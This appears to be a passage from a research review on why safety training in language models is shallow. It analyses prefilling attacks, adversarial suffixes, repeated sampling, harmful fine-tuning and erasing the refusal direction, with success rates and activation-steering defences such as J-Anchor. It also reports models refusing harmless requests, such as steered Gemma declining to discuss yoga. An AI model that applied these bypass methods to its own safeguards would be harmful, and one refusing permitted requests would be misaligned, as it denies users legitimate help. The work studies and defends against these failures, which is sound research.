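As the model gets better at refusing and $p$ falls from 0.5 to 0.01, the signal for learning to turn back becomes 50 times weaker, while the signal for the opening becomes only about 25 times weaker. The signal for turning back weakens because fewer sampled answers contain it. At $p = 0.5$, about 500 of 1,000 sampled answers open with "Sure", and about 50 of those turn back. At $p = 0.01$, only about 10 open with "Sure" and one turns back, so training has one good example to reinforce.

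Razin, Zhou and colleagues had already proved part of this in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023). They showed that the expected gradient for a request is close to zero whenever the scores of the model's answers to it hardly vary, even if the average score is far from the best possible. In the example, the standard deviation of the score falls from 0.50 to 0.09. Common optimisers such as Adam rescale the gradient for a whole batch at once, so requests with nearly constant scores still contribute very little compared with the others. Young's contribution is to divide the signal among the positions in the answer.

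The signal in the example weakens but never reaches zero. Suppose training follows these gradients in very small steps, with a separate parameter for each choice and no other term in the loss. By the time $p$ has fallen from 0.5 to 0.01, the probability of turning back has risen from 10% to 19%. It reaches 50% only when $p$ is about 0.0001, which takes more than a hundred times as much training. A developer who stops when the model refuses 99% of the time will have a model that still complies after about four out of five bad openings.

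### Refusals that continue by themselves

In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) give an explanation for why training changes mainly the first tokens that doesn't depend on harm. A base model can already continue a refusal that somebody has started, so the later tokens of a refusal in the training data are roughly what it would have predicted anyway, and it has little to learn from them.

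The size of this effect depends on the probability $P$ that the model gives to the next token of the example. The softmax function turns the model's token scores into these probabilities. For the loss $-\log P$, the gradient with respect to the correct token's score has size $1 - P$. If the example's answer to a harmful request starts with "I" and a base model gives that word a probability of 0.02, the gradient has size 0.98. For a later word with a probability of 0.99, the size is only 0.01.

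Lyu and colleagues build a theorem on this. It assumes that beyond some position $t_c$, the base model gives every next token in the training answers a probability above $1 - \epsilon$. For SFT this only has to hold for the refusals, whereas for DPO it must also hold for the harmful answers in the pairs. The gradient of the next-token probabilities beyond $t_c$ then has a size below

$$C\sqrt{2\epsilon}$$

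where $C$ limits how strongly the scores respond to the parameters. The first training step therefore hardly changes the late predictions. Since the model is still confident there, the second step hardly changes them either. Lyu and colleagues extend the argument to any fixed number of steps, with $\epsilon$ growing slightly each time, and conclude that training with SFT or DPO leaves the late predictions close to those of the base model.

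Lyu and colleagues also checked the assumption on Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, using 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. For both kinds of answer, the base models' probability for the next token rose sharply after the first few positions, then levelled off at around 0.5, whereas the theorem assumes a value close to 1. They argue that 0.5 is already high for ordinary language, since the same thing can be said in many ways. They present the result as support for a softer version of their assumption, not as verification.

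The gap is too large for the theorem to be informative about these models. With $\epsilon = 0.5$, the factor $\sqrt{2\epsilon}$ equals 1, and the quantity it limits can never exceed 1 for any set of probabilities, so the bound holds trivially. By the simpler measure, a probability of 0.5 means that later tokens pull on their scores with an average strength of 0.5, compared with at most 1 for the first tokens. The pull is therefore reduced by half at most, and a refusal of 325 tokens has far more late tokens than early ones.

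The theorem also requires each training step to be smaller when there are more steps, which limits how far training can move the model in total. Real training can move the model further. In the DPO experiments by Kumar and colleagues, even tokens far into a harmful answer became much less likely.

A weaker version of the argument may still be right. Nearly all refusals begin with the same few words, so the early gradients from different examples point the same way and add up. The wording differs more later in the responses, so those gradients may partly cancel. But Lyu and colleagues did not measure gradients by position, so this remains a guess.

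The argument also has a more basic limit as an explanation of prefilling attacks, because in SFT it concerns the later tokens of a refusal. Even if the gradients on those tokens were large, they would mostly teach the model a particular wording for refusals. They wouldn't directly teach it what to do in the middle of a harmful answer, because the training examples contain no such situation.

### Position, or the point of decision?

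In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, the AAAI 2026 version of their paper, Bach and colleagues attribute the pattern to token position itself, arguing that SFT, RLHF and DPO share a structure that favours early tokens. One reason they give is that a later token depends on a longer context, which dilutes its gradient as it passes through the network. The other is that every later prediction uses the early tokens as context, so parameters that affect early positions receive gradients from many terms of the loss.

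They define a measure of this as the size of the gradient of $\log P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$ at each position $t$, but report no measurements. Their evidence is the fall in KL divergence from earlier to later tokens in the answer, which is the pattern they set out to explain.

There are good reasons to doubt the argument. These models are transformers, a type of network in which each position can draw directly on any earlier one, and a prediction at position 200 passes through as many layers as one at position 2. The gradients that later loss terms send back through the early tokens also improve the later predictions, so they don't explain why those predictions would stay unchanged. Base models also learned to predict text with the same kind of loss, and they are very good at continuing long texts, which they would not be if that loss had little effect on late tokens.

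Qi and colleagues measured gradients by token position, but during training that weakened safety rather than training that instilled it. When they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful answers, the gradients were much larger for the first few tokens. The loss was also much higher on those tokens, as expected for a model that had learned to open with a refusal. The result therefore fits the simpler explanation that unexpected tokens produce large gradients at any position.

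Young's account instead predicts that the largest changes will occur where the outcome is decided, which needn't be at the start. Mathematics is a useful comparison because the first word of a solution doesn't settle whether the solution will be correct. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) compares a base model with a version that reinforcement learning had made better at competition problems. The researchers let the base model write the solutions but substituted the trained model's token at certain points where the two disagreed. Substituting the trained model's usual first word, "Alright", alone recovered 35% of the improvement, and the later substitutions recovered another 56%. So the opening matters even in mathematics, but in this case most of the useful changes from reinforcement learning came later.

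*ShallowDefend* reports that the divergence in its models peaks near the point where they decide whether to answer, not at the first token. When the researchers overwrote that decision, the reply became safer or less safe to match. Both results fit Young's account better than an account based on token position alone.

### Where preference data carry their signal

The training data could also contribute to the early concentration. If one can usually tell from the first sentence which of two answers people will prefer, then training on preferences has little reason to rely on the rest. Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Shallow Preference Signals*, tested this by cutting the answers in three preference datasets short and training models on what was left. (The first author is Xuan Qi, not the Xiangyu Qi who led the work on shallow safety alignment.)

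They first trained reward models, the networks that supply the scores in RLHF. They then used a benchmark called RewardBench to measure how often these models gave the better of two answers the higher score. The table shows the models' percentage accuracy on the benchmark's safety questions, where random guessing would give 50%.

| Training data | Full answers | First 50% | First 40% | First 33% | First 25% |
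|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 82.2 | 80.7 | 79.5 | 81.6 | 80.3 |
| UltraFeedback | 74.2 | 76.3 | 78.5 | 73.8 | 67.6 |
| RLHFlow | 67.3 | 66.2 | 64.4 | 59.9 | 60.8 |

Given only the first quarter of each answer, the Skywork model kept 94% of its advantage over guessing, and the other two kept 73% and 62%. Much of the signal about safety therefore comes early, though how much depends on the dataset.

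DPO gave a similar result in comparisons of general quality, which did not test refusals. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct won 21.5% of comparisons against a standard opponent before DPO, 24.9% after training on full answers, and 25.2% after training on only the first half of each answer. Training on only the first quarter gave no improvement, with a win rate of 21.1%.

"Early" has a looser meaning here than in the work on prefilling. A quarter of a 300-token answer is 75 tokens, far more than "Sure, here is". The later parts also carry some information. An existing DPO model predicted people's preferences better as the researchers let it use more of each answer.

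These findings matter for Young's theorem because RLHF lowers the harm score that a reward model assigns, which may differ from the actual harm. Young acknowledges that a reward model may have its own harm horizon as an artefact of training. In the two-choice example, suppose the reward model scores an answer only by its first word. "Sure" would then get the same bad score whether or not the answer later turned back, so $I_2$ would be exactly zero and the language model would never learn to turn back, however often it began with "Sure". The truncation experiments show that the opening is often enough to learn a fairly accurate score. They don't show that any reward model is as extreme as the one in this example, since a network trained on full answers may well use all of them.

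### Can standard training produce deep alignment?

Young concludes that standard objectives "cannot produce deep alignment, regardless of optimization quality". This is stronger than the mathematics supports.

The gradient is exactly zero only if the first $k$ tokens have fully settled the harm score. A softmax gives every token some probability, however small, so a model can in principle always switch to a refusal. After "Sure, here is", the answer contains nothing harmful yet and a refusal would keep it safe, so the zero-gradient theorem doesn't apply. It does apply once an answer has revealed so much that no ending could improve its score. For the short prefills that cause most of the trouble, only a weaker result holds, namely that the signal is small because the model rarely produces such openings itself.

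Young also argues that shallow alignment is the best solution to the usual objective, which is to minimise

$$\lambda\, \mathbb{E}[\text{Harm}(y)] + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_\theta \,\|\, P_{\text{base}})$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how heavily harm is weighted against staying close to the base model. Young shows that at the minimum, the divergence at position $t$ is at most of the order of $\lambda^2 I_t$. But Young assumes that $\lambda$ is small, so that training moves the model only slightly. Real safety training moves it further, since base Llama-2-7B complied with most of the HEx-PHI requests and the aligned version complied with none.

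The two-choice example shows how much this assumption matters. If the model's probabilities can vary freely, training to the exact minimum multiplies the odds of turning back after "Sure" by $e^{\lambda}$. Suppose the base model has $p = 0.5$ and $r = 0.1$.

- With $\lambda = 0.1$, the probability of turning back rises only from 10% to 11%.
- With $\lambda = 5$, it rises to 94%, while the probability of opening with "Sure" falls to about 10%.

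So under strong pressure, the best solution to the standard objective is a model that nearly always recovers after opening with "Sure". The rarity of that opening slows learning but doesn't change the optimum. If the model seldom says "Sure", failing to recover adds little to expected harm, but learning to recover also adds little to the divergence penalty, and the two effects cancel out. For this optimal model, a plot like that of Qi and colleagues would rise, from a divergence of 0.38 at the first token to 1.96 after "Sure". Since the plots for real models fall, their training probably stopped well short of this optimum, or else their reward models rewarded recovery only slightly.

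The equilibrium result also treats each position as if it had its own parameters. Real models use the same parameters at every position, so an update driven by the first token can also alter predictions at the hundredth. Young considers this in an appendix and predicts that, beyond the harm horizon, an aligned model's predictions may differ from the base model's, but it should be no more likely than the base model to turn back. Young reports no experiments. Testing the prediction would require measuring both the divergence between the models and the probability of turning back at many depths.

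The closest evidence, from Kumar and colleagues, goes against Young's conclusion. Harmful openings succeeded much less often after ordinary DPO than before it. This doesn't refute the gradient theorem, which concerns answers that the model samples itself. DPO trains on fixed pairs, and because the rejected answer is harmful from beginning to end, its gradient covers situations that the model would rarely reach by itself. But Young's conclusion is meant to cover standard training methods, including DPO.

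Supervised fine-tuning provides an even more direct test. Lyu and colleagues trained two copies of Llama-2-7B-Chat on the same harmful requests and refusals, with the same loss and settings. For one copy, the refusal came straight after the request. For the other, it came after the first 50 tokens of a harmful answer. With a 25-token harmful prefill, attacks succeeded 75.3% of the time on the first copy and 3.8% on the second. With 100 tokens, twice the length used in training, the rates were 84.3% and 20.9%. An attack counted as successful if the next 50 tokens contained none of a list of typical refusal phrases, so these rates measure whether the model started to refuse, not how harmful its answers were. Both copies received the same amount of extra training, so that alone can't explain the difference between them.

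The first copy therefore stayed shallow because it lacked examples of harmful beginnings, not because of its loss function. Young's own remedy is consistent with this. It adds a penalty for failing to turn back after harmful beginnings that come from outside the model, and Young cites the success of such training data as support. Whether this counts as a new objective or as new data is largely a matter of definition. This leaves a narrower claim, that a model trained on refusals, or on its own mostly safe answers, gets few chances to learn how to recover from a harmful beginning.

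Reinforcement learning can also supply those chances, but the result depends on which tokens are penalised. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) describes training with forced openings in which each token is penalised for harm that follows it within a set distance. The trained models' harm score on prefilled requests was between 0.05 and 0.12 when that distance was one or two tokens, and between 0.33 and 0.47 when it was about 100. The scores were higher at the longer distance because the penalty also fell on the forced opening, and learning to avoid such an opening does not make a model safer when somebody else writes it.

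## What happens inside the model when its answer is started for it

Ordinary safety training gives a model few examples of recovering from a harmful opening, but this doesn't explain what goes wrong inside the model when somebody supplies one. The prefill might keep the model from detecting the harm, so that it processes the request as if it were harmless. Or the model might still detect the harm, but the prefill keeps this from triggering a refusal. Both would produce the same text, so researchers have to examine the model's internal computation to tell them apart.

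### Reading and changing activations

At each token, a language model computes a list of numbers called an activation, which the model's layers update one after another. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba, has 28 layers. A process called attention lets the update at one token use the activations of earlier tokens.

The numbers mean nothing to a human reader, so researchers fit simple classifiers to them. A linear probe takes an activation $h$ and computes

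$$\sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ come from labelled examples, such as harmful and harmless requests. If the probe also works on new requests, the activations distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. The model may still make no use of that distinction. To find out whether it does, researchers change the activations along a chosen direction and watch what happens to the answers.

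Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, did this for refusal in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each model and subtracted one average activation from the other:

$$r = \bar h_{\text{harmful}} - \bar h_{\text{harmless}}$$

They computed this difference at several layers and tokens and kept the version that worked best. With $\hat r$ for the same direction scaled to length 1, the replacement

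$$h' = h - \hat r\,(\hat r \cdot h)$$

erases whatever part of an activation lies along it. The models had refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions, and after the erasure they answered many of them. Adding $r$ had the opposite effect. Google's Gemma 7B then declined to list the health benefits of yoga, on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

The refusal direction is useful for influencing a model's behaviour, but it does not fully explain how a model refuses. In the original experiments, after the direction was erased, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers to 79.9% of requests when it had no system prompt, but to only 22.6% when it had its standard one. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, compared 11 kinds of refusal and found a different direction for each, although steering along any of them led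 to a similar trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) reports that in four models that reason before they answer, erasing the direction worked less reliably and typically reduced their performance on harmless reasoning tasks by 5–30%.

### Harm and refusal at neighbouring tokens

Researchers find the refusal direction by comparing harmful requests with harmless ones. Because chat models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones, the direction could represent harm, refusal or a mixture of both. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) used harmful requests that a model had answered and harmless ones that it had refused to tell harm and refusal apart.

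The researchers looked at activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the chat template, the fixed markers that follow the request and open the model's turn. At the end of the request, activations grouped by whether the request was harmful, so a harmful request that the model answered still resembled other harmful requests. At the end of the template, they grouped by whether the model refused, and the same request resembled the harmless ones that the model answered. In a LessWrong post on this work, the researchers explain that they chose these tokens because removing the template makes a chat model refuse far less often. Part of the decision to refuse therefore seems to form at these markers, just before the point where a prefill begins.

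To test causation, the researchers followed harmless requests with a question about whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to reply "Certainly" or "No". Pushing the activations along the harm direction changed the reply from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing them along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The first result is good evidence that the harm direction does not just represent refusal, because a push towards refusing should not produce "Certainly". The second result is weaker evidence. A reader of the post objected that "No" is an answer to the question, not a refusal, and the researchers replied that the refusal direction may simply make the model produce words of refusal. If so, the model would reply "No" whether or not its assessment of the harm had changed.

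Some attacks work by hiding the harm in a request. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, measured the harm and refusal signals in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on requests disguised in different ways. One disguise left the harm signal high and lowered the refusal signal, another lowered the harm signal, and a third lowered both. Once the models were writing the harmful answers, the harm signal returned, strongly for the first two disguises and moderately for the third. Chua and colleagues conclude that the models recognise what they are writing, but too late to stop. However, they derived the direction used to measure harm at this stage by comparing harmful answers with harmless ones, so a high reading may reflect the subject of the text as much as any assessment of it.

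A test that doesn't involve activations gives similar evidence. In *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026, led by a different Zhao) interrupted answers with the words "Note that this is" and measured how readily Qwen2.5-7B would continue with "illegal and unethical". It did so more readily in harmful answers than in harmless ones, and the contrast was clearer during the answer than at its end. The test shows that the model has some awareness of the harm, but not what overrides it. The researchers think a drive towards fluent continuation does, which is a reasonable guess.

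### A harm reading that a prefill cannot change

A prefill leaves the request exactly as the user wrote it. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, studied what follows from this, mostly in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Asked directly, the model refused all of 100 harmful requests. When its answer began with "Sure, here is", it refused 3%. A linear probe at the last token of the request gave the requests it then complied with an average harm score of 0.975, compared with 0.055 for harmless requests. Three other small models gave similar results:

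| Model | Refusals, asked directly (%) | Refusals after the prefill (%) | Harm score, requests complied with | Harm score, harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100 | 3 | 0.975 | 0.055 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 98 | 5 | 0.981 | 0.048 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 63 | 0 | 0.958 | 0.044 |
| Phi-3-mini-3.8B | 100 | 0 | 0.907 | 0.122 |

The prefill cannot change the harm signal that the probe reads. In these models attention runs only backwards, so the activation at token $i$ depends only on tokens 1 to $i$. The prefill comes after the request, so the activation that the probe reads is exactly the same with and without it, as Kwon points out. The scores therefore aren't evidence that the signal withstood the attack, but they do show that the models had built a strong representation of harm for requests they went on to answer. That representation remains available to later tokens through attention,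 which leaves the question of why it no longer leads to a refusal.

The model's internal harm signal still seems to have some influence. With a weaker opening, Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 41 of 70 harmful requests and answered 29. In a random pair of one refused and one answered request, the refused one has the higher harm score 63% to 72% of the time, depending on the layer. The length of the request and the number of alarming words predicted the outcome no better than chance. Seventy requests is a small sample, but the result fits the odds calculation with "Sure", where harm counts against compliance and a strong enough opening outweighs it.

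Kwon tested whether the probe was responding to alarming vocabulary by using harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program). These scored only 0.21 on average, although the model wrongly refused 59% of them, so the model can also refuse requests that the probe scores as low in harm. Removing the alarming words from harmful requests changed neither the score nor the refusal rate. However, the probe does depend on phrasing. Harmful requests from a different dataset scored only 0.49, compared with 0.97 for requests like those in its training data.

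### Putting the refusal back

If the representation of harm is intact but no longer produces refusals, supplying it again during the answer might restore them. Kwon added the harm direction to the activations at layer 12 while the model processed the prefill and wrote the next tokens. The table shows how often refusal returned, depending on where the direction was added.

| Where the harm direction was added | Refusals (%) |
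|---|---|
| Nowhere | 3 |
| First position only | 9 |
| First half of the response | 42 |
| Second half, at double strength | 6 |
| Whole response | 41 |

The "response" in this experiment was only 22 tokens long, with four from the prefill and 18 from the model. The first half ended about seven tokens after the prefill, so the experiment doesn't compare the beginning of a full-length answer with its end. After an addition in the second half, the model also had few tokens left to produce a recognisable refusal.

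Restoring refusal depended on changing how the model processed the prefill, and then on continuing the change for a few more tokens. When Kwon changed only the processing of the tokens that the model wrote, refusal returned in at most 3% of cases, even in the early part of the answer. In the same series of tests, applying the change to the prefill and the first generated token restored refusal in 10% of cases, and extending it over the rest of the first half raised this to 57%. The wording of the prefill also mattered. The harm direction restored refusal in 86% of cases after the single word "Sure" and a comma, but in only 6–12% after a long and specific opening.

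Any large change to the activations can disrupt a model, which may then refuse for that reason alone. In one control, replacing the whole activation at the start of the response with an average from harmful requests restored refusal in up to 100% of cases, but so did an average from harmless requests, so restored refusal isn't enough to show an effect specific to harm. In a fairer test at two fixed settings, the harm direction restored refusal in 48% and 33% of cases, compared with averages of 14% and 16% for random directions of the same size. The effect is therefore partly specific to harm and partly due to disruption of the model.

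A different intervention worked better. Kwon recorded the average activation over the early part of the answer, once when the model was refusing without a prefill and once when it was complying after one. The difference,

$$d = \bar h_{\text{refusing}} - \bar h_{\text{complying}}$$

came from 260 requests. Adding it during the first half of the response to 100 other requests raised refusals from about zero to 74%. A random change of the same size had no effect, and refusals of harmless requests rose only from 12% to 18%. On Phi-3-mini the procedure restored 69%.

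This shows that the model can still refuse after a compliant opening if its internal state is changed in the right way. It is weaker evidence about why the model doesn't refuse without that change. The average was taken over words the model wrote while refusing, such as "I'm sorry", so it must contain traces of them. Adding the difference may therefore have worked partly by making such words more likely, regardless of how the model assessed the request.

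### Cutting attention to the prefill

The experiments so far show where a counter-push helps, but not how the prefill leads the model to comply. The prefill might switch off something that safety training built, or the model might just continue it as it would any other text. To distinguish these possibilities, Kwon stopped the early part of the answer from drawing on the prefill.

Attention assigns each earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to one. For the first nine tokens that the model wrote, Kwon set the weights of the four prefill tokens to zero and raised the others so that the total was still one. Before this change, the prefill had received only about 8% of the total weight on average. As a control, Kwon removed the same amount of weight from other tokens in the prompt. The crucial step was to repeat the experiment on base models, which have had no safety training. If the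 prefill worked by disabling something that safety training produced, removing its weight should matter much less in these models.

| Model | Measure | Nothing cut (%) | Prefill cut off (%) | Equal weight cut elsewhere (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, aligned | Refusals | 3 | 24 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, aligned | Harmful content | 51 | 18 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, base | Harmful content | 64 | 25 | 64 |
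| Qwen2.5-7B, base | Harmful content | 68 | 30 | 66 |

The harmful continuation broke down in the base models much as it did in the aligned one. It depends on early attention to the prefill in both kinds of model, so safety training can't be the source of that dependence. This dependence is the internal form of autoregressive consistency. Safety training changes what happens once the prefill loses its influence. The aligned model sometimes refuses, whereas the base models just stop producing the harmful material.

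The result counts against the idea that the prefill defeats a safety mechanism that would otherwise operate deep in the answer. It is consistent with shallow alignment, which holds that safety training leaves the base model's habits largely in place after the first few tokens. But it doesn't show that the model must follow those habits, because it doesn't compare models whose safety training reached different depths. Kwon suggests training two such models and repeating the cut on both, which would test the hypothesis much more directly.

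Even with the prefill cut off, the aligned model refused only 24% of requests, so some of the effect remains unexplained. The cut could not affect the first token after the prefill, because the model predicts that token from the activation of the last prefill token. The compliant answer was therefore already one token longer by the time the cut took effect.

A small part of the effect is also specific to safety training. When the cut made the compliant continuation less likely, 24% of the lost probability went to refusal words in the aligned model, compared with 3% in the base model. This could be a suppressed refusal mechanism becoming active again, or merely the aligned model's default when it has nothing else to continue. Kwon's measurements don't distinguish between these explanations. A further experiment showed only that the shift towards refusal doesn't run through the early feed-forward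 blocks, the parts of each layer that process each token separately.

The 3% is also evidence that Kwon's base models had no refusal mechanism for the prefill to disable. Base models can refuse, but if these had such a mechanism, more of the lost probability should have gone to words of refusal.

Most of this evidence comes from models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. The prefill itself also worked on larger models, though less well, lowering refusals from 98% to 24% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 100% to 15% on the 14-billion-parameter Phi-3-medium. Cutting attention in the aligned 7B model reduced harmful content from 16% to 0% but did not increase refusals. This fits the idea that the harmful text continues the prefill and that refusal is only one of several things that can replace it. The rise in refusals may therefore be specific to small models. Kwon works alone, and nobody has yet published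 a replication.

Kwon counted refusals by searching for standard phrases, a method that can count a confused or evasive answer as compliance. To check for this, Kwon read a sample of 50 answers written after the prefill. Of the 48 without a refusal phrase, 45 were clearly harmful, so counting errors do not explain the main result. When the harm direction was added, many of the answers counted as compliant were harmless evasions, so the count for that condition understates the number of safe answers.

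In other circumstances a model may suppress refusal more actively. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, trained a probe to predict refusal and followed its score through the reasoning stage of several poorly aligned models. The score stayed high while the models reasoned about a harmful request, then dropped sharply at the fixed tokens that close the reasoning. They traced the drop to a small number of attention heads, the units that carry out attention within a layer. Switching off 3% of these heads brought the attack success rate below 10%. Kwon switched off each of the 336 heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B one at a time and found none that refusal needed. The two results are compatible because Kwon's search wasn't designed to find heads that suppress refusal. For the same reason, it doesn't rule out that such heads also contribute to prefilling attacks.

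### How the two signals change along a prefill

Kwon's probe reads one token before the prefill begins. In *J-Anchor*, Yang, Zhao and Li (2026; not the group that measured the branching factor) tracked harm and refusal through the prefill and into the answer in a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

They used a tool called the Jacobian lens, which translates activations into vocabulary. For layer $\ell$ it computes the average

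$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h^{\text{final}}_{t'}}{\partial h^{\ell}_{t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

over many ordinary texts. This describes how a small change at layer $\ell$ alters the final activations at the same and later tokens, and so which words it makes more likely. The researchers took a list of refusal words, such as "sorry" and "cannot", and a list of words for harm, such as "illegal" and "dangerous", and used the lens to find the directions that favour each. They scaled the scores so that 0 is the average for harmless requests and 1 is one standard deviation above it.

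All 572 cases began with the same compliant opening. It led to a harmful answer in 383 of them and failed in 189. These are the average scores at layer 19:

| Signal | Outcome of the attack | First prefill token | Last prefill token | While the model writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Succeeded | 1.57 | 0.72 | 0.23 |
| Refusal | Failed | 2.16 | 1.66 | 1.58 |
| Harmfulness | Succeeded | 1.55 | 1.30 | 1.15 |
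| Harmfulness | Failed | 1.56 | 1.57 | 1.80 |

In the successful attacks, the refusal signal lost more than half its strength over the prefill, while the harmfulness signal lost about a sixth. By the end of the opening, the model still clearly registered harm, but its tendency to refuse was much weaker. Yang and colleagues call this refusal-state erosion.

This is compatible with Kwon's finding of an unchanged harm reading because the measurements come from different tokens. Kwon measured at a token before the prefill, which the prefill cannot affect. The table covers tokens in or after the prefill, whose activations can depend on everything up to that point, so the harm reading there can decline a little while the reading at the request stays fixed.

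The gap between 0.23 and 1.58 in the last column partly restates the outcome, because a model that is writing "I cannot" will naturally score high on refusal words. The scores within the prefill are more informative, since all the cases share the same words up to that point and can differ only in the request. Here the refusal signal was already lower at the first token in the attacks that later succeeded, while the harmfulness signal was nearly the same in both groups. Just before the prefill, the harmfulness signal was somewhat higher in the successful attacks (3.80 against 3.38). In this model, a weaker harm signal therefore does not explain why some requests get through. Kwon found a modest link between harm scores and refusal, but with a much weaker opening and a different model.

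The harmfulness scores of 3.80 before the prefill and 1.55 at the first prefill token are on different scales, so the difference between them isn't evidence of a steep fall. The researchers calibrated the first against harmless requests and the second against harmless answers.

It is less certain whether the prefill's compliant wording causes the erosion. Kwon tracked a similar score at the start of the answer and found that it fell from 2.80 to 0.22 when the answer began with "Sure, here is". It fell further, to −0.82, when answers to the same harmful requests began by announcing a fun fact. The reading at any token depends heavily on the token itself. Yang and colleagues did not report a comparison with a harmless opening, so some of the decline in both signals may occur after any opening that isn't a refusal.

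Ordinary text continuation would also produce a falling refusal signal. The lens measures how strongly an activation favours words such as "sorry", and those words become less likely with each word of a compliant answer. The measurements show that the inclination to refuse fades as the compliant text grows, but not why it fades.

The researchers then turned the observation into a defence called J-Anchor, which changes activations without retraining the model. It measures the harm and refusal signals at the marker that opens the model's turn, before the prefill begins, and uses them to set a target for the refusal signal. Whenever that signal falls below the target, J-Anchor adds the difference. On Llama-3.1-8B, it reduced the success rate of the fixed opening from 54–65% to at most 3.8%, depending on the set of requests. With 500 tokens of harmful text prefilled, the rate fell from 88–90%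 to at most 2.5%. Another defence re-inserts turn-opening markers in the middle of an answer and measures the harm signal there.

Its ablations, which change or remove one part at a time, provide evidence about the broken link between harm and refusal. When the researchers set the target from the refusal signal alone, attacks with 500 tokens succeeded 31–44% of the time. The harm signal from before the prefill evidently contains something that the refusal signal lacks, and reconnecting it to refusal protects the model. Random directions gave little protection on Llama, where 80.5% of such attacks still succeeded on one set of requests. But on Gemma 4 E4B, random directions worked almost as well as the real ones, and only 0.3% of attacks succeeded, so for that model the benefit may come largely from disturbing the harmful continuation.

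In another variant, the researchers left the 500 prefilled tokens unchanged and corrected only what the model wrote afterwards. Attacks on Llama then succeeded 2–8% of the time. In Kwon's experiment, changes that left the prefill alone had almost no effect. But Kwon added a harm direction at a single layer, while J-Anchor pushes directly towards refusal across roughly the middle half of the layers and repeats the push whenever the signal drops. A model can therefore return to refusing after a long harmful opening, though in these experiments it needed a strong and repeated push.

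## Adversarial suffixes, random sampling and fine-tuning as tests of the claim

Qi and colleagues also apply the hypothesis to attacks that get the model to write the compliant opening itself. The attacker does this by altering the request, sampling many answers or training the model further. If shallow alignment explains these attacks too, they should work mainly by changing the start of the answer, and protecting the start should stop them.

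### Getting the model to write the opening

An attacker uses a program to search for an adversarial suffix, and the search needs a target. The complete harmful answer would be an awkward target, since the attacker doesn't have it and the model could word it in countless ways. The usual target is the probability of a short compliant opening. With $x$ for the request, $s$ for the suffix, $o$ for the opening and $r$ for the rest of the answer,

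$$P(o, r \mid x, s) = P(o \mid x, s)\; P(r \mid x, s, o)$$

The search optimizes only the first factor. This is enough if the second is already high, and prefilling experiments suggest that it often is. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, suffixes succeeded for 65.6% of a set of requests from AdvBench and 36.5% of the HEx-PHI requests, not far below the 42.1% for a five-token prefill. The suffix rates are averages over the three most successful of ten searches, and the model had its safety-oriented system prompt in the suffix test but not in the prefilling test.

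Qi and colleagues conclude that suffix attacks work by "exactly exploiting" shallow alignment. That is a natural reading, but the suffix may also make the model more likely to continue after a harmful opening, because it remains in the context while the model writes the rest. Some disguised requests weaken a model's internal harm signal, and a suffix might do the same. Deleting the suffix once the model has written the opening would test this. If the harmful answers continued at the same rate, the opening alone would explain them.

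Repeated sampling needs no special input, because a model that nearly always starts with a refusal will occasionally start with something else. Qi and colleagues tested a version in which the attacker varies the sampling settings and keeps the most harmful answer. The attack succeeded on 54.9% of the HEx-PHI requests.

Such a high figure doesn't require a high chance of success per attempt. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model fails to open with its usual refusal in 3.2% of attempts, and that half of these bad openings lead to a harmful answer. Each attempt then has a 1.6% chance of success, and 50 independent attempts have a 55% chance of producing at least one harmful answer. If the model recovered from 19 out of 20 bad openings, the figure would drop to about 8%. It would also drop to about 8% if the model still recovered from only half of its bad openings but produced a tenth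 as many. Both suffix and sampling attacks became less successful after training on safety recovery examples, but we can't tell from this whether the model learned to recover from bad openings or just became less likely to produce them.

### Six steps of harmful training

Fine-tuning lets researchers follow the change in the model token by token. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers, then asked it the HEx-PHI questions directly.

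| Gradient steps (updates of the parameters) | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate (%) | 1.5 | 22.4 | 76.4 | 87.9 |

The loss and the gradients were largest at the first few tokens. To see what changed as a result, the researchers let the fine-tuned model $\pi_\theta$ answer harmful requests and computed

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x, y_{<t})\,\big\|\,\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot\mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

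at each position $t$ of its answers. This curve also peaked at the first tokens. Unlike the comparison of aligned and base models on answers by GPT-3.5, it follows text that one of the two models wrote itself. By the chain rule, the values therefore add up, on average and apart from the effect of the sampling settings, to the divergence between the two models' whole answers. Here it is fair to say that the training spent most of its divergence on the opening.

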